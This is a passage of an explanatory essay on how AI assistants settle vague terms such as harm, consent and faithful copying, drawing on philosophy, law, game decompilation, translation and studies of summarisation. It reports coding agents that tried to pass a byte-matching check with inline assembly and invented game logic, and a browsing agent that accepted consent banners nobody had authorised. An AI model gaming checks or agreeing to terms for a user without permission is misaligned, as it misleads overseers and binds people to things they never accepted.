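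People with a stake in whether an action counts as harm have an incentive to choose a baseline that favors them. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks that AI agents create, would fix the baseline by contract. The baseline is the available action that serves the same purpose with the least commitment in the outside world. For example, an agent about to send a payment might instead draft it for approval. The company that runs the agent can't change the baseline after seeing the price, which prevents manipulation. But the people who write the contract must still choose a baseline, and the people the agent might harm may have no say in it.

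### Inferring an AI's view of harm

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied how well an observer could, in theory, infer from an AI system's behaviour how much harm it expects to cause. They treat the system as if it had a causal model of the world, and assume that it correctly predicts how often each of its actions succeeds. The observer sees the same success rates but can't see the model.

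They found that the observer can narrow the AI's expected harm to a range but can't usually find the exact figure. Suppose an AI doctor prescribes one of the two treatments, and the observer knows only that 80% of patients survive with it and 50% without. The AI might expect anywhere from 0 to 20% of all patients to die from the treatment when they would have lived without it. This range is the same for both treatments, so the observer can't tell whether the AI believes it is giving the harmless drug or the harmful one.

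The observer also has to choose the baseline for this calculation. Bellot and colleagues worked out the result for counterfactual harm and report that behaviour sets similar limits for some rival accounts. Behaviour is even less informative about fairness, because on a counterfactual definition it never reveals whether an AI expects its decisions to be fair. Developers who want to know what an assistant counts as harm would therefore need evidence about its reasoning as well as its behaviour.

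### How developers weigh harm

Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists considerations for weighing harm instead of defining it: how probable the harm is, how much difference Claude's action makes, how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects, whether Claude is its proximate cause, whether anyone consented, how responsible Claude is, and how vulnerable the people involved are. Claude has to judge how these weigh against the benefits. OpenAI relies more on ranked rules. The table compares the constitution with the root rules in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec and the later revision that made minimising harm one of five values.

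| Factor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Claude considers the plausible reasons people might have for making a request | The revision asks models to account for foreseeable consequences |
| Causal distance | Harming someone directly is worse than helping a person who then chooses to do harm | For catastrophic risks, contributing is enough to break a root rule; for physical harm, the rule concerns direct harm |
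| Consent | Counts in favour of helping, for example if users risk harming only themselves | A user's request can lift a default, such as the one against abuse, but not a root rule |
| Doing nothing | Never automatically safe | The fallback if two root rules conflict |

The companies differ most clearly on how to treat inaction. A model that does nothing when its rules conflict treats inaction as the baseline, at least in those cases. This is predictable and sensible for a system that might be mistaken, but it can leave someone without help they were owed. Anthropic tells Claude that unhelpful answers have drawbacks, including the loss of useful information and support, so refusing doesn't guarantee that Claude avoids harm.

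Anthropic's list also contains both sides of the dispute about backup causes. Claude should give less weight to a harm if the information is freely available, as the counterfactual account would. It should give more weight to a harm if Claude is the proximate cause, even if the harm might have happened anyway. These considerations will often agree. If someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, the answer is easy to find, and any misuse would be someone else's choice. They conflict if Claude is asked to carry out a harmful act that another program would otherwise perform, and Anthropic leaves that conflict to Claude's judgment.

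Claude should also hold itself to a higher standard for things that nobody asked it to do. Anthropic considers a financial adviser more culpable for moving a client's money into bad investments unprompted than for doing so on the client's instructions. The client loses the same amount either way, so an assistant told only to minimise harm would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

Anthropic and OpenAI both include harm to themselves. Anthropic asks Claude to be careful about legal, financial and reputational damage that Claude's own actions could cause the company, but not to favour the company's interests more generally. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals behind its Model Spec. When such goals conflict, it has the model follow the chain of command.

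### Everyday harms

One could object that these puzzles are rare. An assistant that deletes the only copy of someone's wedding photographs, for example, has harmed them on every account in this section. The owner would still have the photographs if the assistant had done nothing or had done its job properly. The owner is also worse off than they had a right to expect, and losing the photographs is bad in itself.

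Beckers and colleagues' own analysis supports this reply. When a person has ended up below the default level and the act is compared with a particular alternative, the counterfactual account and the definition of strict harm can disagree only if the person would have been exactly as well off under the alternative, as Batman would have been with the cannonball on its way.

The reply therefore holds for acts that take something from a person who had it, would have kept it and was entitled to it. That covers most of what people mean when they tell an assistant not to break anything. The reply is weaker for advising people, sharing out scarce help or planning far ahead, because there are often several obvious alternatives and somebody loses under each. It also doesn't settle what belongs in U. Even if an act that makes people worse off counts as harm under every account, that doesn't determine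 whether a patient who was frightened but not injured is worse off in the relevant way.

Even a simple report can require the assistant to choose what counts as harm. Suppose one of the hospital's incident reports describes a diagnosis that came a month late, but the patient recovered just as well as she would have with a prompt one. The delay caused no harm if the assistant counts only what happened to her. But the harm to be expected when the delay began might have been substantial, since other patients with the same symptoms would have got worse. The formula can measure either kind of harm, and the hospital's request for reports that describe harm doesn't specify which to use.

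## What counts as consent?

Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether anyone consented to a harm, and some instructions depend on consent more directly. The clinic with the research register, for example, wanted its assistant to remove everyone who had not consented. In *Deception and Consent*, the philosopher Tom Dougherty describes this kind of consent as giving up a right, which releases someone else from a duty. A patient who consents to an injection gives up her right not to have the nurse touch her arm, and the nurse may then give the injection.

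### What a record can show

Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or a communication. Suppose a patient means to refuse to join a clinic's study but ticks the wrong box, and writes a year later to explain. If consent is a communication, he gave it when he ticked the box and is withdrawing it now. If it is a state of mind, the clinic never had his consent and has used his data without permission for a year. Whichever view is right, an assistant that works from the forms will treat him as consenting until his letter arrives. It then has to choose a view before it can decide whether to delete the past year's data.

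People also disagree about how much someone has to know to consent. On what Dougherty calls a duty-first approach, consent is valid if the person asking for it met certain duties, such as explaining the risks and not lying about them. On an awareness-first approach, it depends on what the person giving consent understood. If a nurse explains a risk correctly but the patient hears "one in ten thousand" instead of "one in ten", his consent may be valid on the duty-first approach and invalid on the awareness-first one. Hospital records often include what a nurse explained but seldom whether the patient understood it, so an assistant that relies on them will tend towards the duty-first approach.

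### Silence and ticked boxes

The clinic's register also included a woman who read a letter about the study and never replied. Website owners face the same problem when visitors ignore cookie banners, the notices that ask them to accept tracking. In Germany and Spain, a visitor who ignores the banner has refused consent, but in California that visitor is opted in, according to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026). *Senseful Consense* (2026) describes a study in which 68% of visitors ignored or closed the banner, 25.4% accepted all cookies and 5.3% rejected them all. If closing a banner counts the same as ignoring it, 25.4% of visitors agreed to tracking under the German rule and 93.4% under the Californian one.

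A pre-ticked consent box records agreement even from customers who ignored it. An assistant that later reads the form in a database can't tell whether the customer ticked the box or just left it ticked.

Assistants that browse the web have to respond to consent banners too. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) showed three older models a cookie banner they could safely ignore. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted the cookies in all ten of their trials, and GPT-4o in none. No model opened the detailed settings. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) told an agent running on a small open model to visit pages and dismiss any overlays in its way. The agent often dismissed consent banners by accepting them, though nobody had told it to agree to anything, and more scripts from outside companies then loaded.

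### Lies about the act and lies about its circumstances

Lawyers have long distinguished two kinds of fraud. Fraud in the factum is a lie about the nature of an act, as when a doctor passes off a sexual act as a medical examination. Fraud in the inducement is a lie about something else, such as the doctor's qualifications, that persuades a person to agree. Traditionally, only fraud in the factum cancels consent.

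The distinction is hard to apply, as two New York cases show. In *Commonsense Consent*, the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers describes a man who, in the 1880s, persuaded a woman to board a ship to Panama by promising her work as a governess, when he meant to put her in a brothel. The court held that her consent to board didn't count and that he had kidnapped her. Two years later, someone lured a young man onto a ship to Mexico by promising him $35 a month, when the job paid one Mexican dollar. The court called this "a shabby trick, but not a crime." Both passengers knew they were boarding a ship, and both lies were about the job at the other end. To treat the cases differently, a court would have to count the kind of work as part of the act and the pay as a circumstance.

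In *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, Dougherty (2013) rejects the distinction and argues that a lie cancels consent whenever it hides a deal breaker, a fact that would have made the person refuse. In one of his examples, Aisha wants to bring her dog into the flat of someone who loathes Chihuahuas. She tells him it is a Great Dane, he hands over his key, and he comes home to a Chihuahua. Aisha can't defend herself by saying that he agreed to let in her dog, because he agreed only to a Great Dane.

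Dougherty applies the same reasoning to sex. He argues that it is seriously wrong to have sex with someone without their valid consent, and that lying to them about a deal breaker makes their consent invalid. Getting sex through such a lie is therefore seriously wrong, even if the lie is about the liar's job or love of animals. Many people would call these lies sleazy but minor. Dougherty replies that they are assuming some reasons for refusing sex are better than others, when each person should decide that for themselves. By his test, a false belief about something the person doesn't care about does not invalidate their consent.

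Critics think the test invalidates too much consent. *Consent and Deception* defends the ordinary view that some deceptions, sexual or otherwise, are more serious than others. In *Not What I Agreed To*, Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021) argue that a deceived person may give valid consent, but to a different act from the one that takes place. They use conventions of language to decide which lies make it a different act, and conclude that secretly removing a condom does but telling a white lie doesn't. Haggling is also awkward for a test based on deal breakers, because Dougherty himself accepts that a car owner may mislead a customer about the lowest price she would take, even though the customer would have refused to pay more if he had known it.

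### How ordinary people judge

Sommers gave American adults short stories in which someone lies about a known deal breaker, and asked whether the other person had consented. In one, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank, who is married, tells her he is single. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated her consent at 77 on average, and only 12% gave a rating below 50. They also rated the wrongness of Frank's behaviour at 85.

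The results were similar in cases that didn't involve sex. The average was 67 for a patient whose surgeon lied about insurance coverage, 73 for buyers whose seller lied about termites, and 82 for someone who allowed a search after the police lied about what they were looking for.

People were much less willing to say a woman had consented when a man got her agreement by means other than lying. On a seven-point scale, they rated consent at 5.5 after a lie about being married, 3.9 when the man had got the woman very drunk, and 3.2 when he had threatened to reveal a secret. They also saw less consent after some lies than after others. When a man got into a woman's bed by pretending to be his twin brother, who was her boyfriend, the average rating on the 100-point scale was only 26.

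This might be because people care a great deal about whom they sleep with, or because a partner's identity is part of what the act is. Sommers separated these explanations in an experiment with 604 people. In one story, Brett volunteers for a medical examination in front of students to help them learn. Some participants read that the professor lied about whether the students would learn anything. Others read that he promised to examine Brett's abdomen but examined his ears instead. People thought the lie about learning mattered more to Brett, but that the lie about which body part would be examined undermined his consent more.

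Popular judgment therefore roughly follows the old legal distinction. This is nearly the reverse of Dougherty's test, under which Brett's consent is still valid if he would have been equally happy to show his ears, but is not if he would have stayed at home had he known the students would learn nothing. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) later looked for a way to identify the essence of an act without relying on judgments about consent. She found that a test of how people use the word "by" to describe actions predicted their answers.

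### How language models judge

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated the experiment with eight language models, using another of Sommers's stories. A customer buys something to earn reward points for a trip. He hardly cares what it is, because he plans to give it to charity. In one version, the shop assistant lies about the product, calling a camera a bicycle. In the other, the assistant lies about whether the purchase earns points.

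Arbel wrote 202 personas, each with an age, job, religion, politics and temperament, and randomly assigned each one to a version of the story. For each persona, all eight models answered once in that role and once without a role, which gave 3,232 judgments. Each judgment came from a new session, so a model couldn't adjust its answer to match an earlier one. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the 1,616 judgments made in a persona's role.

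| Rating | Lie about the product | Lie about the points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, people | 3.68 | 4.72 | +1.04 |
| Consent, models | 2.08 | 2.42 | +0.35 |
| Importance to the customer, people | 5.46 | 6.31 | +0.85 |
| Importance to the customer, models | 5.00 | 6.41 | +1.40 |

(Some differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding.)

Like people, the models rated the lie about points as more important to the customer but less damaging to his consent. Seven of the eight matched the direction of people's answers on each question. This is good evidence that they weren't just repeating legal doctrine, which usually holds that lies about what matters to the victim cancel consent. But the models' difference in consent was only about a third the size of the human one, and their difference in importance was about two-thirds larger. They also gave much lower ratings for consent than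 people did in both versions. Arbel suggests that safety training may be responsible, but the experiment can't show that.

### From ratings to decisions

An assistant that decides whom to charge or whose data to keep has to determine whether each person consented. If it counts a rating above 4, the midpoint of the scale, as consent, the average human ratings imply that the customer consented despite the lie about points, but not despite the lie about the product. Dougherty's test gives the opposite answer in both cases if the points were a deal breaker and the product wasn't. An assistant that had fully absorbed the popular view would therefore treat some people as consenting when, on Dougherty's view, they did not.

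The models in Arbel's study had learned only part of it. Their average ratings are below 4 in both versions, so with this cutoff they would match Dougherty's view about the points but not about the product. No cutoff would match his view on both. The models rate consent higher after the lie about points, so any cutoff that counts the customer as consenting after the lie about the product also counts him as consenting after the lie about points.

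Dougherty's test doesn't fully fit the shop case, because he leaves aside agreements that create obligations, such as purchases. But Brett only gave permission for an examination, and people judged his case the same way.

### Is the popular answer neutral?

Arbel hopes models can become something like a dictionary of what ordinary people find reasonable, which judges and regulators could consult. A developer might also want an assistant to use "consent" as most people do, but that would mean taking the majority's side, as it would with "person". A shop might tell its assistant to refund everyone who didn't consent to their purchase. Customers the shop deceived about points, who had no part in writing that instruction, would get their money back under Dougherty's reading but not under the popular one.

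The popular view is also a substantive theory. In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021) found that ordinary people think valid consent requires the capacity to make autonomous decisions, but doesn't require using it. Sommers points out that the popular view imposes one standard of what matters on everyone, regardless of what each person cares about. She adds that surveys show what people think, which may not be what is right or what the law should be. According to Dougherty, popular views of sex in particular call for caution because they have changed a great deal in recent decades. A model trained on old text could reproduce opinions that many people have since abandoned.

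Sometimes the public has no single answer for an assistant to match. When Sommers described a man who lied about having HIV and infected his partner, the average rating was 49, with about half of the respondents on each side. An assistant that reported 49 as the public's view would describe an opinion few people held.

### An assistant accepts the terms

Suppose Dana asks her AI assistant to order prints of her wedding photographs from a website, and not to agree to anything without her consent. The company promises "no subscription" on the front page. At the checkout there is an empty box for accepting the terms of service and a pre-ticked one for sharing her details with partners. The terms include a charge of $2.99 a month and let the company use customers' photographs in its advertising. The assistant reads all of this and has to decide whether to go ahead.

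If Dana's assistant clicks "I agree," it is unclear who has agreed. The law firm FBT Gibbons, in *Contracting by Agent*, asks whether the acceptance that counts is the user's earlier configuration or the agent's later click. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act may bind Dana whichever counts. *Anumati* (2026) explains that a contract an electronic agent makes under this law binds the person it acts for, even if they don't know about it. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* describes a narrower rule in Europe, where an agent's acceptance binds the person it acts for only within the authority they gave it. An exception for apparent authority could apply if Dana had given the website reason to think her assistant was free to agree.

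Whether a contract binds Dana is a different question from whether she consented. If consent is a state of mind, she hasn't consented to the advertising, because she has never thought about it. If consent is a communication, the website has received one in her name, but she told her assistant not to send it.

The monthly charge raises the dispute about deception again. The website lied about the cost but told the truth about the prints, so her consent is valid under the old legal distinction. Under Dougherty's test, her consent is invalid if the charge is a deal breaker for her. Ordinary people's views fall somewhere in between. Arbel also gave the models a story about a hidden $2.99 fee, and all eight put their ratings in the same order as people did. The models rated a court as likely to enforce the fee, the customer's consent to it as less clear, and its fairness as lower still. An assistant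 that judged the monthly charge this way might accept the terms because it expected a court to uphold them.

But the customer in that story didn't know about the fee, and Dana's assistant does. If it clicks without telling her, she remains uninformed because of her own assistant as well as the website. Dana also can't consent for the wedding guests whose faces would appear in the advertising. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the problem that an agent may affect bystanders who have never dealt with it.

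Some developers set rules about consent in advance. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* forbids Claude to make purchases or create accounts in the browser, even with the user's permission, and requires explicit permission before Claude grants any authorisation. Dana would therefore have to place her order herself. An assistant with fewer restrictions could ask her about every clause, but *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that people who are constantly asked for consent get used to agreeing, as they have with cookie banners.

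The assistant would do better to untick the box about partners, stop before accepting the terms, and tell Dana about the monthly charge and the advertising. She might object to one and not care about the other. To pick those two clauses out of a long document, the assistant has to estimate which facts would change her mind, so it needs something like Dougherty's test even if it shares the popular view of consent.

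## What makes a copy, summary or translation faithful?

The clinic's order to keep a faithful copy of its research register left open whether to correct a woman's birth year from 2091 to 1991. Every copy differs from its original in some way, even if only in the paper it is on, so we can judge whether it is faithful only if we know which properties it has to preserve. People usually know this for everyday objects. Someone who has a key copied wants the copy to open the same door and doesn't mind if the new key is a different colour.

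Copies of computer files are nearly as easy to check. An assistant can compute a checksum for each file, a short code that depends on every byte in it. If the two checksums match, the files' contents are almost certainly identical. But copying can leave the checksum the same and still change the file's name, its date or the list of people who may open it. This rarely matters for holiday photographs, but for a lawyer who has to show when someone last edited a contract, the date may matter more than anything in the text.

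Reformatting a document changes its bytes on purpose, so a faithful copy has to preserve something more abstract, usually the words and numbers. The line between format and content isn't always obvious. Spreadsheet programs used to turn the names of certain genes, such as SEPT2, into dates, and the errors spread through so much published research that in 2020 the committee in charge of gene names renamed the genes. In George Herbert's poem "Easter Wings", the long and short lines form the shape of wings, so running them together loses part of the poem even though every word is kept.

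### Types, instances and forgeries

Philosophers distinguish a type from its instances. "The cat saw the dog" contains five words if we count instances but only four if we count types, because "the" occurs twice. A copy is a new instance of the same type as the original, but everything belongs to many types. A paperback of *Emma* is an instance of the novel, of one edition and of one printing. A friend who wants to read it will accept any edition, a scholar who has to cite page numbers needs the same edition, and a collector may insist on the first printing. Someone who says "Get me a copy of this" hasn't specified which type the copy should belong to.

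In *Languages of Art* (1968), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman called a work autographic if even the most exact duplicate of it would not be genuine. Paintings are autographic, since a perfect duplicate of Rembrandt's *Lucretia* would still be a forgery if someone passed it off as the original. Works of music and literature are allographic, which means that any correct copy is as genuine as any other, so someone could forge the manuscript of a Haydn symphony but not the symphony itself.

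Goodman explained the difference by notation. An alphabet or a musical score determines which features of a copy matter, so a printer can change the ink and the typeface of a poem as long as the spelling stays the same. Painting has nothing like an alphabet. Nobody can dismiss any feature of the canvas as irrelevant, so the only test is historical, namely whether Rembrandt painted it. (An autographic work need not be unique. An etching can have dozens of genuine instances, all printed from the artist's plate.)

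Goodman held that a performance with one wrong note is not a performance of the work at all. Musicians find that absurd, but he argued that if one wrong note made no difference, a series of one-note changes could lead from Beethoven's Fifth Symphony to "Three Blind Mice". Copies of copies can drift in the same way. If an assistant makes one harmless correction each time it copies a document, the last copy can be far from the original even if each one closely matches the one before it. Tolerating small changes is therefore safer if the assistant checks each version against the original.

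### Rebuilding a video game

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into the machine code that computers run. Companies usually sell only the machine code. Hobbyists who want to understand an old game, or play it on a new machine, try to reconstruct source code for it. This used to take years, but in 2026 AI agents made it much faster. Projects set very different standards for what the agents had to reproduce.

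The strictest projects use matching decompilation, in which the new source code must compile to the same machine code as the original, which guarantees the same behaviour, including the original bugs. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes how Maurice Heumann rebuilt the 2009 shooter *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. After a month his agents had produced readable code that ran, but they had invented some of the game's logic and removed other parts. Heumann then wrote a check that compares each rebuilt function, a small unit of the program, with the original byte by byte. Almost two months later the agents had rebuilt 99% of the functions, and 83% of them matched.

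Even Heumann's byte-by-byte check skips the addresses of calls and data, because these differ in the rebuilt program, and instead tests whether each one leads to the right target. A match also doesn't show that the source code is useful to a reader. His agents tried to pass the check by writing inline assembly, instructions that correspond almost directly to machine code. This defeats the purpose of recovering readable source, so he banned it.

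Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, also requires the source code to look like something a developer of the period could plausibly have written, as well as match the bytes. According to PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код Resident Evil 4 для GameCube полностью декомпилировали с помощью нейросетей*, Aditya Singh's agents rebuilt a byte-identical *Resident Evil 4* in under a week, but the project needed 782 special markers, some of them empty pieces of assembly code, to make the compiler produce the right bytes. That code would probably do less well by Lewis's standard.

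Someone also has to specify which version is the original. Singh's project reproduces a prototype from November 2004, not the version that went on sale. PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код культового файтинга Super Smash Bros. Melee полностью декомпилировали* reports that the rebuilt *Super Smash Bros. Melee* matches version 1.02 of the game. It may therefore not match a particular player's disc.

Other projects aim only for the same behaviour. The developer banteg rewrote *Crimsonland*, a 2003 shooter, in another programming language and said on Hacker News that the result matched the original behaviour "faithfully". Yet the rewrite corrects 17 listed bugs and sets of typing errors unless the player opts out. One bug on the project's *original bugs* page affects a bandage that is supposed to restore up to 50% of a player's health. The original program multiplies the player's health by a random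 whole number from 1 to 50 and caps the result at 100, so someone with 20 points recovers completely on 46 of the 50 possible numbers. The rewrite adds between 1 and 50 points instead.

A copy that corrects the bandage is faithful to the game's description of it, while a copy that leaves it uncorrected is faithful to the game people played. The clinic has the same problem with 2091, except that it can look up the woman's age. Most choices about copying only involve missing details, but the bandage is closer to a contested case because a historian and a designer could disagree about whether a program's mistakes are part of the work.

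A copy can also reproduce an original's appearance better than its function. Engadget's *AI software clones are coming for big-name companies like Adobe* describes Photocraft, a free imitation of Photoshop whose makers call it a one-to-one replacement. Its menus are so similar that the reviewer could use it immediately, but it couldn't open Photoshop's own files. That limitation might not bother a beginner, but a designer with ten years of Photoshop files could hardly use Photocraft.

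Some customers want a copy of a program that does the same thing with different code. In the United States, copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. One programmer can therefore describe what a program does, and another can build a new program from that description without looking at the original. PC Gamer's *This AI open-source cloning software shows the gaping hole in code copyright* reports on a service that does this with AI and promises "legally distinct code". A byte-identical copy would be a success for Heumann but useless to this service's customers.

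Similarity scores can hide these differences. The security firm Intezer used AI agents to rebuild a piece of malware, and a comparison tool rated the result 92.8% similar to the original. In Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026), the researchers explain that the score is "a statement about shape", meaning the program's structure. They tested the rebuilt program's behaviour separately, and required code that was readable, idiomatic, free of bundled libraries and compiled only from what the agents had written.

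Hobbyists disagree about what decompilation is for. Luke Street, who ran a site that tracked decompilation projects, announced in October 2026 that he was closing its public index. GamesRadar's *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* quotes him as saying that decompilation is mainly for research into how games work. He also complained that people now use "decomp" to mean a version that runs on a PC, according to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing*. An assistant asked to "decompile this game" could therefore satisfy one group and disappoint the other.

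### Translation

A translation changes every word, so spelling can't be the test of whether it is faithful. Goodman held that a translated poem is not an instance of the original poem. Most readers are less strict and ask a translator to preserve the meaning, but meaning includes several things that can conflict. For example, "This sentence is in English" is true, but a word-for-word French translation is false. A translator can keep the sentence true by making it say that it is in French, but then it is about a different language.

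Sometimes the translator has to add information. English uses "you" for friends and strangers, while French has the familiar *tu* and the formal *vous*. An assistant that translates a manager's email into French must choose how familiar the manager sounds, though the English doesn't specify this.

In 1964 the American linguist Eugene Nida distinguished formal equivalence, which stays close to the original's words and structure, from dynamic equivalence, which tries to affect new readers as the original affected its first ones. In one of his examples, Paul's letter to the Romans tells Christians to greet each other with a holy kiss, which J. B. Phillips translated as "a hearty handshake all round". An English congregation following this version would probably behave much as Paul intended, but a historian who relied on it would get a false idea of how early Christians greeted each other.

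What counts as faithful depends on what the text is for. A hospital translating a drug leaflet wants patients to understand the dose, even if that takes an extra sentence. When a witness's statement is translated for a court, the court wants the hesitations and contradictions kept, since a fluent version could make the witness sound more reliable than they were.

### What a summary may leave out

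Faithfulness is harder to define for a summary because a summary has to leave things out. Suppose a study reports that 58% of 212 adults under 65 had fewer migraines after taking a drug. The summary "The drug prevents migraines" contains no invented facts, but it makes the finding sound as if it applied to everyone, and a doctor with an eighty-year-old patient needs to know about the age limit.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured this kind of broadening in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a summary as an overgeneralisation if it contained any of three things that the original didn't: a conclusion that dropped numbers and applied to a whole category, a conclusion in the present tense, or a recommendation for action. The table shows how many texts out of 100 contained such a conclusion when models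 summarised abstracts from medical journals.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in four of these five models. Peters and Chin-Yee's prompt warned against inaccuracies without mentioning scope, so the models may have applied it only to factual errors. An instruction to keep the past tense and name the group that took part might work better, but Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test one. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

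They also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written of the same medical articles for a journal. The models' odds of including a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times the experts'. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that chatbots were five times more likely to oversimplify, but odds are not probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries had included a generalised conclusion, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the experts' rate.

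Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the original texts and didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, so a summary could fail their test and still be true. They accept that the public often wants to know what a result means for people today, not just for the volunteers in a trial. Some of their categories are also stricter than many readers would be. Changing "reduced pain" to "reduces pain" broadens a claim, but people who follow science news may hardly notice. Some audiences may notice more than others. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generics in science communication* that statements like "statins reduce cardiovascular events" are especially likely to mislead when different audiences interpret them differently.

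All ten models are now old. The newer ones in the study tended to generalise more than the older ones, although Claude models stayed close to the originals. The usual evidence that AI has solved summarisation doesn't show whether current models still overgeneralise. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists three kinds: people prefer models' summaries, AI judges prefer them too, and they contain fewer invented facts than human ones. A summary could succeed on all three counts and still turn a finding about 212 adults into a finding about everyone. AI judges can also favour their own output.

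Coverage is a separate property. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) scored how closely summaries resembled each part of their source. Average scores ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and from 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. The difference is small, but it could matter in a medical report that lists side effects last.

### Two identical strawberries

Yudkowsky, who proposed the test for nonpersons, also devised a task about copying. Someone asks an AI to put two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level on a plate, and to do nothing else of consequence. He wanted a goal that takes one sentence to state but that only an extremely capable AI could achieve. He asked whether anyone could build an AI that would do this and then stop, without wrecking the world in the process.

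The task has to specify the level at which the strawberries must match, because "identical strawberries" could mean something trivial or something impossible. If they only have to look alike, a patient shopper could find two in a market. If they must have the same genes, two berries of one variety nearly qualify, because growers propagate strawberries by cloning, so the flesh has practically the same DNA, though the seeds differ. At the other extreme, quantum mechanics rules out a machine that can copy the exact state of any object put into it.

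To match at the cellular level, two berries need the same kind of cell in each place. The molecules inside those cells can differ, which makes the task conceivable. But the instruction doesn't specify how alike two cells have to be, or how long they have to stay alike, and the berries would begin to diverge as soon as their conditions differed.

### Copying a person

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagines a scanner on Earth that records the state of every cell in his body and destroys the body. A machine on Mars then builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers his life and intends to finish his book. Parfit asks whether this is a way of travelling or a way of dying.

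"The same" can mean having the same qualities or being one and the same thing. Two billiard balls can be the same in every quality and still be two balls. The replica has the same qualities as Parfit, but that doesn't establish that it is him. In a second version of the story, the scanner leaves the original alive, so there are two people. The one on Earth learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days.

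Parfit argued that identity matters less than people think. Suppose surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. If only one operation had worked, most people would say he had survived. When both work, he can't be both patients, because they are two different people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. It seems he no longer exists. But Parfit couldn't see how this could be as bad as death, since his relation to each patient is the same as it would have been to a single survivor.

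Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called relation R. Connections include remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention, and keeping a belief or character trait. Connectedness comes in degrees. Parfit called a person strongly connected from one day to the next if at least half as many connections hold as do over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of these strong connections. Relation R, unlike identity, can hold between one person and two successors.

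Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, used duplication to support the opposite view. He imagined a man called Charles who wakes up with what seem to be Guy Fawkes's memories. Charles's brother Robert could wake up in the same condition, and they couldn't both be Guy Fawkes. Williams concluded that having someone's memories isn't enough to be that person, and that being the same person requires having the same body.

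The American philosopher Eric Olson argued in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is an organism and survives as long as its biological life continues. Part of his case is that a human animal is sitting in your chair and seems to be thinking. If you were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair. His view also explains how you could once have been a fetus. An awkward consequence is that if surgeons moved the thinking part of your brain into another body, someone would wake up with all your memories, but you would be the unconscious organism left behind.

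These views differ on what would count as a successful copy of a person. One possible copy is an emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce how someone's brain works. Another is a chatbot made from a dead person's messages. Eugenia Kuyda, who later founded Replika, built one in 2016 from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko.

| Case | Parfit: does what matters continue? | Olson: does the person continue? |
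|---|---|---|
| An emulation, after the scan destroys the body | Yes, if the emulation has a mind | No |
| An emulation, while the original lives on | Yes, in both | Only as the original organism |
| A chatbot made from messages | Hardly at all | No |
| A patient in a permanent coma | No | Yes |

Parfit's view is much less favourable to the chatbot than to the emulation because text messages preserve so little of a person's psychology. Mazurenko's texts could mention a holiday without containing his memory of it, and most of what anyone remembers never gets into a text message. A model could imitate his wording very well but have almost none of the psychological connections that make up relation R. His friends may have wanted something else from the chatbot, such as the sound of his jokes, and it could be faithful to that.

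A family that asks an assistant for a "faithful" chatbot of their mother would still have to choose a standard. The chatbot could repeat only opinions she had written down, or it could infer what she would have thought about events after her death. If she used to say cruel things about her sister, leaving them out would make the chatbot kinder but less like her. Family members might disagree about which version was really her, even if they had all read the same messages.

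Emulations could make ordinary instructions difficult. Suppose a company runs two emulations of a retired engineer, both started from the same scan an hour ago, and tells its assistant to delete any duplicates from the server. The emulations have since talked to different colleagues, so their files no longer match. An assistant that compares checksums will keep both, while one that treats them as copies of the same engineer will delete one. On Parfit's view, nearly everything that mattered about the deleted emulation continues in the other, apart from the last hour. On Olson's view, neither is the engineer, so the assistant would have to ask whether each is a person in its own right. If the two had been running for twenty years, hardly anyone would call them duplicates, but they would not have stopped being duplicates on any particular day.

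## Where do the defaults come from, and can they be written down?

An assistant told to flag harm or delete duplicates has a default interpretation of "harm" and "duplicates" before its principal explains them. That interpretation develops in stages, from the model's pretraining text to the operator's prompt.

### From training text to prompt

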